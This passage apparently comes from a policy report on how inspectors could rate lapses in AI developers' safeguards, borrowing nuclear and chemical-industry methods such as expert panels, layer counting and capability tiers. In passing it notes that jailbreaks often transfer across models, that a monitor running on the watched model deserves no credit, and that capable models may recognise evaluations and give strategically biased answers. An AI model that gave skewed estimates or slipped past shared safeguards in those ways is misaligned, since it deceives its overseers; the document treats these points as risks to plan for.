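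These scores measure what developers promise in writing, and their actual practice may be better or worse. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. The scoring also involves judgment, and the researchers work at SaferAI, which develops risk-modeling methods and helped one of the 12 developers, G42, write its framework. Some developers have since changed their frameworks, including Anthropic, which replaced its own in February 2026. Even so, the finding that developers had not published probabilities does not depend on how the criteria were weighted.

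### What a mandate for AI would need

The main argument for a mandate is that people learn a lot by building a risk model, even if its final number is unreliable. Reactor owners found hundreds of things to improve, and their engineers learned how accidents could develop. An AI developer that had to trace every route to its AI model might similarly notice that one route had no filter. The reactor owners' submissions also showed how much analysts disagreed, which nobody could have measured if only a few plants had built risk models.

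The argument against requiring risk models is that their numbers may look more trustworthy than they are. Developers would choose their own assumptions, and a low estimate would help them defend a release or a weaker safeguard. In 1988, the NRC told nuclear plant owners that a probabilistic risk assessment could support requests to change their license conditions. This gave owners a reason to do the assessment well, but also a reason to want a low estimate. By 2000, Lochbaum was complaining that the NRC was letting owners cut tests and inspections based on flawed models.

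A regulator could reduce this danger by using the first round of models only to find and fix weaknesses. Before asking for the models, it would also have to define the end states and publish handbooks on acceptable methods, as the NRC had done before 1988. It would have to insist that developers model each safeguard separately, so that inspectors could use the models to rate findings.

It would also help if every developer modeled the same invented system, with the same safeguards and attackers. Callaway and Wolf Creek unintentionally provided such a test. If developers' risk estimates for an identical system differed tenfold, the regulator would know that a tenfold difference between their real systems might come from the modeling rather than the risk.

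Independent checking would be harder to arrange. Few people could have five years' experience with methods that mostly date from 2025, and many of those who know them best work for the developers. A public body could build its own models, as the NRC did, but it would need every developer's safeguard test results and records of attempted misuse.

The models would also need frequent updates. Owners changed their plants after the examinations, and Lochbaum objected that the public could still see only the outdated versions. A three-year deadline like the NRC's would be too slow for AI, since a developer might have withdrawn the system by the time its risk model was due. It would be better to require a model with each major release or substantial change in the safeguards.

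## Using expert panels to judge severity

AI risk models take many of their numbers from experts, and an inspector can also ask experts directly. If a developer has no risk model, or has one that omits the safeguard that failed, a panel can estimate how much the failure raised the risk. NRC staff who use Appendix M agree on a color through discussion. In expert elicitation, each panel member first gives numerical estimates in private, each with a range, and an organizer combines them by a stated rule. The inspector can then see how much the members disagreed, which a single agreed color would hide.

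### Nuclear precedents

The NRC used expert panels in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five US nuclear plants, to address some important questions that experiments and computer simulations could not settle. One was whether the containment building would withstand the pressure when molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel. The experts studied the evidence on each question, and each gave a probability distribution instead of a single figure. Analysts then averaged the distributions, giving every expert equal weight.

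Two studies of earthquake hazard show how much the choice between a mean and a median can matter. In the late 1980s, one group estimated the hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States for the NRC, and another did so for the electricity industry. At most sites, the two studies had similar medians but very different means. A few high estimates can raise a mean a lot while hardly moving the median. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee investigated the difference and concluded in its 1997 guidance that many of the pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical. The guidance also described four levels of effort, from one analyst reviewing the literature to a full panel with workshops, so that an organization could put more effort into the more important questions.

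In a 2016 white paper, NRC staff collected practical lessons from expert elicitation. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues cite it in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) when arguing that early AI risk estimates will have to rely heavily on expert judgment.

### Running a panel

The AI studies so far have used versions of the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds, usually anonymously, and see one another's answers and reasons in between. One version, the IDEA protocol, can run by email or video call. Experts investigate a question, give private estimates, discuss the results, and estimate again in private. The organizer then aggregates the answers. Experts use the discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and they do not have to agree.

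In the filter example, the organizer might ask how many times a year a malicious user would obtain dangerous help on the affected route with the filter off. Panelists could read the question in several ways. In their pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked how likely a cybercrime group was to create working malware with an AI that could solve a given hacking exercise. The experts wanted to know how strong the victim's defenses were, how long the group had, and whether the AI could solve the exercise every time or only once. The researchers had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

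The question about the filter should therefore define dangerous help, state that the other three layers are working as usual, and specify whether users know the filter is off. It would also help to ask separately how many serious attempts occur and what share get through, because panelists who disagree about the final rate may agree about one of its parts.

Groups of five to 12 usually capture most of the benefit of averaging experts' judgements, according to Hemming, Hanea and colleagues in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. For the filter, the panel might include people who build filters, people who break them, biologists who know where amateurs fail, and analysts who study would-be attackers.

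Seniority is a poor guide to who will estimate well. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of stranded turtles. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups and scored the predictions against later monitoring data. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved the estimates further. Some individuals were more accurate than their group, but their credentials would not have identified them in advance. These results are encouraging, but the reef predictions could be checked against regular monitoring, and the true rate of attempts to misuse an AI model may never be known.

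Before making their first estimates, all panelists should receive the same briefing, including test results for each layer and log data on past attempts. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed judgments without any data to start from. But background figures can also anchor panelists' estimates, so the organizer should leave out the developer's own estimate and the inspector's preliminary rating.

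Panelists then answer four questions about the rate:

1. What is the lowest it could realistically be?
2. What is the highest it could realistically be?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest figures?

People are less overconfident when they choose their own level of confidence for a range than when an organizer asks for, say, a 90% range. The organizer then converts the ranges to a common level, often by stretching or shrinking them in proportion. This can give impossible values when estimates span powers of ten. Suppose a panelist's best estimate is 10⁻³ a year and the lowest figure is 10⁻⁴, with 50% confidence in the range. To get an 80% range, the organizer would stretch the gap below the best estimate by 80/50, which gives a negative lowest rate of −4.4×10⁻⁴. Doing the same on a logarithmic scale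 gives 2.5×10⁻⁵.

Panel members see everyone's figures, discuss them, and then each estimate again. The new figures can differ considerably from the first. For the easiest exercise in the malware pilot, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30%, close to the 25% chance of success without AI.

Finally, the organizer combines the second-round estimates and records the question, the briefing, both rounds of estimates, the reasons and the combining rule. Members can use code names, as the reef participants did, so that outsiders can check the record without learning who gave which estimate.

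### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

A simple average gives careful and careless experts the same weight. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead weights experts by their performance on 10 to 15 test questions whose answers the organizer can obtain but the experts do not know. For each question, experts give a low figure that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

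The organizer scores the answers in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true values match those percentages, so an expert whose ranges miss half the time does badly. Informativeness is higher for narrow ranges, because very wide ones are rarely wrong but not much help. The expert's weight is based on the product of the two scores.

Hemming and colleagues report that weighted averages beat equally weighted ones in 76 of 78 applications. That comparison favored weighting because it used the same questions to set the weights and to test the result. Their own study, which applied Cooke's weights to reef estimates, found that weighting can improve a panel's answers but doesn't always.

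An AI panel could estimate what share of 500 disguised biology questions got past a filter in an unpublished test, or how many accounts a developer banned last month. Both estimates concern common events, so someone could make them well and still have little idea how often a serious attacker turns up.

### When the combining rule decides the rating

Suppose three experts accept the baseline of 10⁻⁴ successful attempts a year but estimate the rate without the filter at 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻², respectively. The table shows what the 40-day outage adds under four ways of averaging their estimates, using the NRC's colors for illustration.

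| Average | Combined rate without the filter (per year) | Incremental risk | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7×10⁻³ | 3.9×10⁻⁴ | Red |
| Geometric mean | 10⁻³ | 9.9×10⁻⁵ | Yellow |
| Median | 10⁻³ | 9.9×10⁻⁵ | Yellow |
| Harmonic mean | 2.7×10⁻⁴ | 1.9×10⁻⁵ | Yellow |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if each expert has a one-in-three chance of being correct and the inspector wants the expected number of events. A one-in-three chance that the rate is 10⁻² makes the expected rate at least 3.3×10⁻³, whatever the other two experts estimate. The simulations of the nine cyberattack scenarios work this way, since each draw uses the figures of one expert chosen at random. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts give noisy estimates of the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

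The third expert's estimate makes up 90% of the total in the arithmetic mean, so it effectively determines the color. Cooke's weights would change the color only if that expert did very badly on the test questions. If the other two experts shared the remaining weight equally, the third expert's weight would have to fall below about 5% to make the finding yellow.

The order of the calculation also matters with the geometric mean. The first expert thinks the missing filter added nothing. If the organizer calculates each expert's increment before taking the geometric mean, that one zero makes the result zero and the finding green. The arithmetic mean gives the same answer in either order.

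Hemming and colleagues note that analysts rarely validate their choice of average. An inspector should at least choose the averaging rule before anyone gives an estimate, and report whether another common rule would have changed the rating. A hundredfold spread is also a reason to question the panel further. The first expert may think the other layers would have stopped the same users, while the third may think those layers hardly work. Testing the layers would settle this disagreement better than averaging the estimates.

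### What panels on AI have found

For the malware pilot, the researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. Two of the seven had misread the question, so the researchers discarded their answers and kept five complete sets. The experts thought that the AI models of early 2025 raised a criminal group's chance of creating working malware from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They thought an AI that could solve all the exercises in Cybench, the study's benchmark, would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

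The researchers split the experts into two groups, which reached different conclusions. For the second-easiest exercise, final estimates ranged from 35% to 45% in one group and from 27% to 28% in the other. The first group reasoned that an AI able to solve hard technical problems would make up for criminals' limited skills. The second thought the exercises were too tidy to indicate much about real malware. If the researchers had convened only the second group, its close agreement could have been mistaken for certainty. Running two separate groups would be worthwhile for an important finding.

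In the larger cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated the parts of one ransomware scenario in two rounds, with an online discussion in between. The researchers then checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best estimate was further from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts' ranges had almost no relation to how unusual their views were. The researchers caution that this does not measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. Even so, an organizer should be wary of giving more weight to whoever sounds most certain.

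The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of the baseline given in the briefing, apparently without noticing the baseline. A panel on the missing filter would probably have similar trouble estimating the number of serious attempts, so the organizer should check for such slips before the discussion.

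*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 broad categories of risk, over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. With practical, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

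These thresholds differ widely, and experts who gave the same percentage may have had different disasters in mind. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. An inspector could use them to decide which kinds of safeguard deserve attention first, but not to estimate how much risk 40 days without a filter added.

The experts in the study rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a consensus when 90% of answers lay within one point of the median. They found consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". A middle rating can mean that most people thought the matter was moderate, or that half thought it trivial and half grave. A panel that rates a finding should therefore publish the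 spread of its answers along with the median.

### AI experts or expert forecasters

Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, have been less accurate about AI, so they may not be ideal panelists. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the figure was $100 billion by July.

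Todd's comparison is informal, and some of the forecasts are his own. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is more favorable, reporting that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error is a concern for the cyber panels, which used Cybench to describe what an AI could do.

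For questions about what an AI model can do, a panel should favor people who know current models well, because an AI background alone is not enough. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd notes that by October 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems. Test questions about recent developments could help the organizer identify panelists who have kept up.

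Superforecasters could still help with questions that depend less on AI, such as how often people attempt biological attacks. They also moderated the discussion in the nine-expert study. Being slow to recognize progress matters less when a panel rates an outage that has already ended, because someone can test the model that was in use. Company leaders had the best record in Todd's comparison, but they have a stake in how inspectors rate their companies.

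### AI systems as panelists

Murray and colleagues also simulated experts by giving an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists to imitate. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. In the filter example, an estimate of serious attempts that was 70% too low would reduce the estimated incremental risk from 9.9×10⁻⁵ to about 3×10⁻⁵. The human estimates may also be wrong, but replacing people with this model would systematically lower the ratings.

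The simulated experts agreed more than the humans did, which may only mean that they were less diverse. All five came from one model, so a flaw in its training could affect every estimate. In some cases, they estimated that attackers would gain less from a more capable AI than from a less capable one.

AI forecasting has improved a great deal since then. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots, but by a margin well within chance. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, so adding more AI panelists is no substitute for choosing good ones. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this because the test left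 out the discussion and updating that superforecasters normally rely on. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so both have a commercial interest in the answer.

To rate the failure of a safeguard such as a filter, the panel has to compare the world with the filter off to the same world with it on, which is a conditional question. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

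Asking AI to rate the danger of AI is also somewhat circular. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided estimates, and its own Cybench score defined the current level of AI ability, so it was partly estimating how much attackers would gain from a system like itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognize such exercises and give strategically biased answers. They also expect policymakers to trust AI estimates less than human ones, even when both are equally accurate.

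An inspector could still use AI systems to look for scenarios or mistakes that the panel missed. These systems should come from a developer other than the one under inspection, and the organizer should keep their estimates out of the panel's average until someone has tested the systems on comparable questions.

### Cost and conflicts of interest

Good panels take a lot of time and money. In the nine-expert study, each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round for the ransomware scenario, and the researchers say the process takes weeks or months. The malware pilot took only two hours and offered each participant $200, but the researchers who ran it thought the experts needed more time. Rating a single finding should take less of both than either study, because the panel needs to provide only a few numbers. An agency could keep a standing group of experts and consult them only when a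 quick evaluation cannot rule out a serious rating.

Finding suitable panelists may be harder than paying them. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that few experts understand both a field such as biology and recent AI development. Many of these experts work for AI companies or hope to. The workshop report recommends that no organization both audit a developer and provide services to it, and suggests assigning evaluators at random to reduce conflicts of interest.

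The existing studies applied a looser standard of independence, which is reasonable for research. One author of the malware pilot was also a panelist, and many of the 272 experts became co-authors of the paper about their answers. For an official rating, the organizer should know each panelist's employer and financial interests, even if the published record uses code names. The developer's engineers can brief the panel and answer its questions, since they know the filter best, but they should leave before anyone gives an estimate.

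## Counting the safeguard layers still working

An expert panel can take weeks, and an inspector may have to rate a finding before one can meet. A quicker method is to count the independent layers of protection that were still working when one failed. If each layer misses one attempt in ten, two layers together miss one in 100 and three miss one in 1,000, so each working layer cuts the remaining risk by a factor of ten. This holds only if the layers are independent. The nuclear and chemical industries both use versions of this method, and many of their rules concern what counts as a layer.

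### The NRC's early worksheets

When the NRC began rating inspection findings by color, its computer models of the plants were not ready for inspectors to use, so it gave them worksheets. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (2000), an inspector looked up the color in a grid, with the likelihood of an accident's first event on one side and the remaining protection on the other. Under the NRC's *Determining the Significance of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (2004), the inspector added scores for the two instead.

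Each score stands for a power of ten, so a chance of one in 100 scores 2. A common event, such as an unplanned shutdown, scored 1 if the fault had lasted more than 30 days, 2 if three to 30 days, and 3 if less than three days. Rarer events scored higher. The inspector then added credits for the protection that remained. In the table, a "train" is a set of pumps, valves and other parts that can do a whole safety job by itself.

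| Remaining protection | Assumed chance of failure | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can restore the failed equipment in time | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| One steam-driven train | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| One ordinary train | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Two or more similar trains | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Two trains of different kinds | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |

A total of 7 or more was green, 6 was white, 5 was yellow, and 4 or less was red.

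In one of the NRC's sample sequences, a reactor shuts down unexpectedly (1), the normal cooling system fails (3), two steam-driven pumps fail (1 each), and operators fail to lower the pressure so that other pumps can take over (2). These numbers add up to 8. If one steam-driven pump had been broken for more than 30 days, the total would be 7, which is still green. If both had been broken that long, it would be 6, which is white.

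Most findings affect several accident sequences, so the NRC added a counting rule: three sequences with the same score count as one sequence a step worse. In its example, a finding affects one sequence with a score of 7 and seven with a score of 8. Six of the 8s become two 7s, which combine with the original 7 to make a 6, and the finding is white. Converted to frequencies, the original scores add up to only 1.7×10⁻⁷ a year, about a sixth of the white threshold. The NRC's *Technical Basis for At Power Significance Determination Process* (2007) explains that the agency wanted the worksheets to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. A green result could end the assessment, whereas a risk analyst could still correct a result that was too high.

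### How the worksheets handled shared failures

The NRC gave similar trains a credit of 3, however many there were, because it assumed that whatever disabled the first two, such as a design fault or a maintenance error, would probably disable the rest. It gave two trains of different kinds a credit of 4 because it did not expect one cause to stop both.

A failure could also reduce a system's credit. Suppose a system has four trains and needs two, and poor maintenance disables one. The remaining three are still one more than necessary, but the 2004 worksheets cut the credit from 3 to 2 because the same poor maintenance might have affected them too. Full credit required at least twice the equipment needed for the job.

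Inspectors also had to look for shared supplies. If several cooling systems all depended on one source of electricity, that source could be the weakest point, and the inspector might have to count those systems as one. Inspectors could give credit for equipment only if the owner monitored its reliability under a federal maintenance rule. They could give credit for repairs by staff only if there was enough time, staff could reach the equipment, staff had a written procedure and had practiced it, and any tools they needed were ready.

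### How well the worksheets worked

In 2001, Troy Pruett, a senior NRC risk analyst, formally objected that the worksheets did not ensure safety. The panel that reviewed his objection agreed that the worksheets could underrate a finding, as Johnson reported in *Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) Concerning the Significance Determination Process* (2002). But it thought the process as a whole rated findings appropriately, because risk analysts checked the results. The panel also questioned what a difference between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ meant when every input was a rough power of ten. Two years after the process began, the NRC had compared only about 18 of the 77 sets of worksheets with fuller risk models.

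In one such comparison, for the Summer plant in South Carolina, the NRC found that the worksheets matched the owner's risk model in 46% of cases, rated the risk higher in 54% and never rated it lower. This suggests that the caution worked, but a method that overrates half of all cases is much better for ruling out serious findings than for confirming them.

The NRC dropped the worksheets because they became less accurate as owners changed their plants, and it preferred moving to computer models over revising every set. It still counts layers in its screening questions. For example, it requires a detailed risk evaluation if two separate safety systems were out of action for more than 24 hours.

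### The event scale's safety layers

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which countries use to tell the public how serious an event was, also covers events that did no harm. For most facilities other than operating power reactors, the rating of such an event depends on the number of safety layers left and the worst accident that could have followed if they had all failed.

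| Layers remaining | Worst accident at levels 5–7 | Worst accident at levels 3–4 | Worst accident at levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A layer should fail only about once in 100 times it is needed. Two alarms that act through the same switch count as one layer. Two pumps count as two layers if each can do the whole job, unless they share a supply that has no backup. Monitoring does not count by itself, because someone must also be able to act on what it shows. A single exceptionally reliable layer, such as a strong steel vessel that staff regularly inspect, can be enough for a rating of 0.

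Raters can then add one level if the event revealed a common-cause failure, an inadequate procedure or a poor safety culture. They may add only one level even if all three apply, cannot go above the maximum for that type of facility, and must not count the same problem twice.

For operating power reactors, the INES rating also depends on how often the protection is needed. Suppose a plant has four emergency generators in case it loses its grid connection. If one fails a test while the others work, the event rates 0. If all four have been out of action for a month, the event would probably rate 3 even though the grid never failed, because power cuts are fairly common. The length of a fault mostly doesn't affect the rating, although raters can consider a lower level if the fault was very short.

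### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical companies use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a hazardous process has enough safeguards. Analysts take one cause and one consequence, estimate how often the cause occurs, and multiply by the chance that each layer fails. They compare the result with the company's limit. Suppose a reactor vessel loses its cooling once in ten years, operators miss the alarm one time in ten, and a pressure relief valve fails one time in 100. The vessel bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ times a year. If the company's limit is 10⁻⁵ times a year, the reactor needs another layer that fails no more than one time in ten.

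The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, published its guidance on the method in 2001. A safeguard counts as an independent layer only if it passes three tests:

- It can prevent the consequence by itself, which means that it must detect the problem and act in time.
- It does not depend on the event that started the accident or on any other layer that the analyst has counted.
- The company can check that it works, through tests, records or inspections.

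To count, a safeguard must also fail no more than about one time in ten. These tests exclude many things that companies list as safeguards. Staff training, written procedures, maintenance and warning signs don't count because they only affect how reliable other layers are. An alarm doesn't count if it uses the sensor whose failure started the accident.

By the same tests, an AI developer's usage policy is not a layer, because it does not stop anyone. A monitor that runs on the model it watches should get no credit if the danger is that the model will misbehave.

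### Counting layers in the filter example

In the filter example, one serious attempt a year must get past a filter, refusal training, account screening and log review, each of which misses one attempt in ten. On the NRC's worksheet, a once-a-year event scores 1 if the fault lasted more than 30 days. The three layers still working add 1 each. The total of 4 means a risk of 10⁻⁴, very close to the calculated incremental risk of 9.9×10⁻⁵.

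The INES rating is less certain. If the worst outcome belongs in the highest INES category, three remaining layers would give a rating of 1. But an INES layer is expected to fail about one time in 100, so two of these weaker layers count as one INES layer, and three count as one and a half. Rounding up to two layers gives a rating of 2, and rounding down to one gives a rating of 3. An inspector therefore has to state how reliable a safeguard must be before it counts as a layer.

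### When one weakness defeats every layer

All of these results assume that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that 1% of attempts exploit a weakness that every layer shares. Each layer still misses one in ten of the other attempts. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then:

s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

Here s is the share of attempts that defeat every layer at once, p is each layer's chance of missing any other attempt, and n is the number of layers working. With four layers, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1.01%. With three, it gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.10%.

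The 1% is invented, but it is in line with the NRC's assumptions about pumps. The NRC assumed that one train fails one time in 100 and that a group of similar trains fails one time in 1,000, so about a tenth of a train's failures have a cause that also stops the others. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor. If each layer misses one attempt in ten, a beta factor of a tenth means 1% of attempts get past all the layers.

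| Assumption | Chance of success with the filter | Chance of success without it | Risk added in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four layers are independent | 0.01% | 0.10% | 9.9×10⁻⁵ |
| 1% of attempts defeat all four | 1.01% | 1.10% | 9.8×10⁻⁵ |
| 1% of attempts defeat the other three, but the filter is independent | 0.11% | 1.10% | 1.1×10⁻³ |

If all four layers share the weakness, losing the filter makes an attempt only about 9% more likely to succeed, rather than ten times as likely. The outage looks minor because the filter was adding little protection. Even with every layer working, an attempt is about 100 times as likely to succeed as one would expect from counting four layers.

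The incremental risk hardly changes, so the outage itself would get about the same rating. That rating leaves out the larger problem, a weakness shared by the layers, which existed before the filter failed and will remain after the repair. Over a year, the shared weakness adds about 10⁻² successful attempts, roughly 100 times as much as the outage. If the developer had committed to independent layers, the inspector should write a separate finding about this weakness.

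The last row shows the opposite error. If the filter was the only layer without the shared weakness, losing it was 11 times as bad as the count indicates. An inspector who finds three layers still working therefore needs to know whether the lost layer lacked a weakness that the others share.

### What AI safeguards may share

Several layers of AI protection often depend on the same technology, people or data. The table lists four things to check.

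| Shared element | How it could defeat several layers | Test of independence |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying model | The filter and the main model misread the same request | Compare their mistakes with those of a safeguard built on a different model |
| One training set | A topic missing from the examples leaves the same gap in the filter and in refusal training | Use test requests from specialists who have not seen the training set |
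| One team | One wrong decision or faulty update affects several safeguards | Check whether one person or one update can change more than one layer |
| One monitoring log | Missing records hide a user from both account screening and log review | Stop the log in a test system and see which layers still work |

Safeguard layers will probably share some failures. Researchers have repeatedly found that a method of getting around one language model's safeguards often works on other models, including those of other developers. Different models also tend to make some of the same mistakes. These results make it hard to justify counting a particular developer's layers as fully independent without testing them, though they do not show how often a serious attacker would defeat all of them.

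Some dependencies are easier to find by asking how the staff work. Suppose the log reviewers in the filter example read only the conversations the filter has flagged. They will never see a request the filter missed, so the filter and log review are one layer. An attempt then succeeds one time in 1,000 with the filter on and one time in 100 with it off. The 40-day outage adds 9.9×10⁻⁴, ten times the original estimate. An inspector could discover this dependency by switching off the filter in a test system and checking whether reviewers still catch anything.

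### Measuring whether layers fail together

A developer can also send the same disguised requests to each layer separately and compare the misses. Suppose the filter and refusal training each miss 100 of 1,000 requests. If their misses were independent, about ten requests should get past both. If 60 get past both, refusal training misses 60% of what the filter misses, instead of 10%, and should get very little credit as a backup to the filter.

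Testing all the layers together takes many more requests than testing each one separately. To be 95% confident that four layers together let through no more than one request in 10,000, testers would need to send about 30,000 requests with none getting through. Testing the layers in pairs takes fewer requests and would reveal many shared weaknesses, though it can miss one that appears only when three or more layers fail together.

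Even a very large sample can understate the risk from an attacker, who can keep trying until something works, then use it again. Pump failures don't involve a deliberate search for conditions that would also break the backup. If one request in 10,000 succeeds, someone who can send thousands of varied requests has a good chance of finding one that works. Developers should therefore also pay skilled testers to look for single approaches that defeat several layers, and give them as much time and as many attempts as a serious attacker might have.

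### When a count is good enough

Counting works best as a first screen. If several strong, dissimilar and recently tested layers remained, an inspector can reasonably rule out the worst ratings. If none remained, or only a weak one, the finding deserves a fuller assessment straight away. An inspector can also use the count to rank two findings on the same system, as long as the lost layers were about equally strong and were missing for similar periods.

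Partial failures are harder to count. Suppose the filter had stayed on but missed half of all attempts instead of one in ten. A strict count would still include all four layers, but over 40 days the fault would add 4.4×10⁻⁵ to the risk, almost half as much as a complete outage. The NRC faced the same problem with a train that could still do its job but had lost a backup pump. It let inspectors start by cautiously assuming that the whole train had failed, and AI inspectors could treat a weakened filter the same way.

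Counting layers can mislead even more when the layers differ in strength. Suppose refusal training misses 1 attempt in 100, account screening misses 8 in 10, and the filter and log review each miss 1 in 10. Losing either refusal training or account screening leaves three layers, but losing refusal training adds about 400 times as much risk as losing account screening. Scores like the NRC's reduce this problem, because account screening this weak would round to a credit of 0.

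Those scores still need support from test results. If nobody has ever tested log review, the developer's claim that it catches nine attempts in ten is a guess. The chemical industry's rules would give it no credit, and the NRC's worksheets treated unmonitored equipment similarly. Without that credit, the estimate for the missing filter rises tenfold, to 9.9×10⁻⁴. The developer could lower the estimate again by testing log review and showing that it works.

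## Using the model's capability tier to stand for consequences

Counting layers shows how much easier a lapse made it to cause harm, but not how bad the harm could be. A missing biology filter gets the same score whether the model can provide little more than textbook information or could guide someone through making a weapon. One proposal is to rate the same lapse as more serious on a more dangerous model, using the model's capability tier to stand for the size of the possible harm. A developer or a law assigns this tier according to the dangerous things the model can do.

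Nuclear regulators already use similar stand-ins for consequences. The NRC's rule for wrongly packaged shipments assigns a more serious color rating when the contents are more radioactive, and the INES table rates an event by how many safety layers remained and the worst accident that could have followed. Inspectors can measure radioactivity, but a capability tier is mostly the developer's own judgment.

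### The tiers in force in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two capability tiers for each, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still used these tiers for the model it released in September.

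Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the protections that Anthropic attached to each threshold when it rewrote the policy in February. For chemical and biological weapons, these are at least the "ASL-3" filters, access controls and security measures. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* covers a later change to the wording of the upper weapons threshold.

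Google DeepMind calls its tiers Critical Capability Levels. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes them as triggers for stricter safety requirements, like the tiers of the other two companies.

| Developer | Tier | What the model could do | What the tier requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release |
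| OpenAI | Critical | Open new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, lower | Help people make known weapons | At least ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, upper | Replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon | At least ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic | High-stakes sabotage | Sabotage important work it has access to | A published account of its capabilities and monitoring |
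| Anthropic | Automated research | Double the overall pace of AI progress | Work towards the goals in Anthropic's public safety roadmap |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Varies by type of danger | Stricter safety requirements |

The laws use the amount of computation used in training instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

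Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, so it is a convenient way to decide who has to follow the rules. It is much less useful for rating a lapse, because it doesn't show whether a model is better at biology or at hacking, and each law has only one cut-off.

### How a model gets its tier

Developers assign the tiers themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Through this process, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, the first of its models to be placed in that tier.

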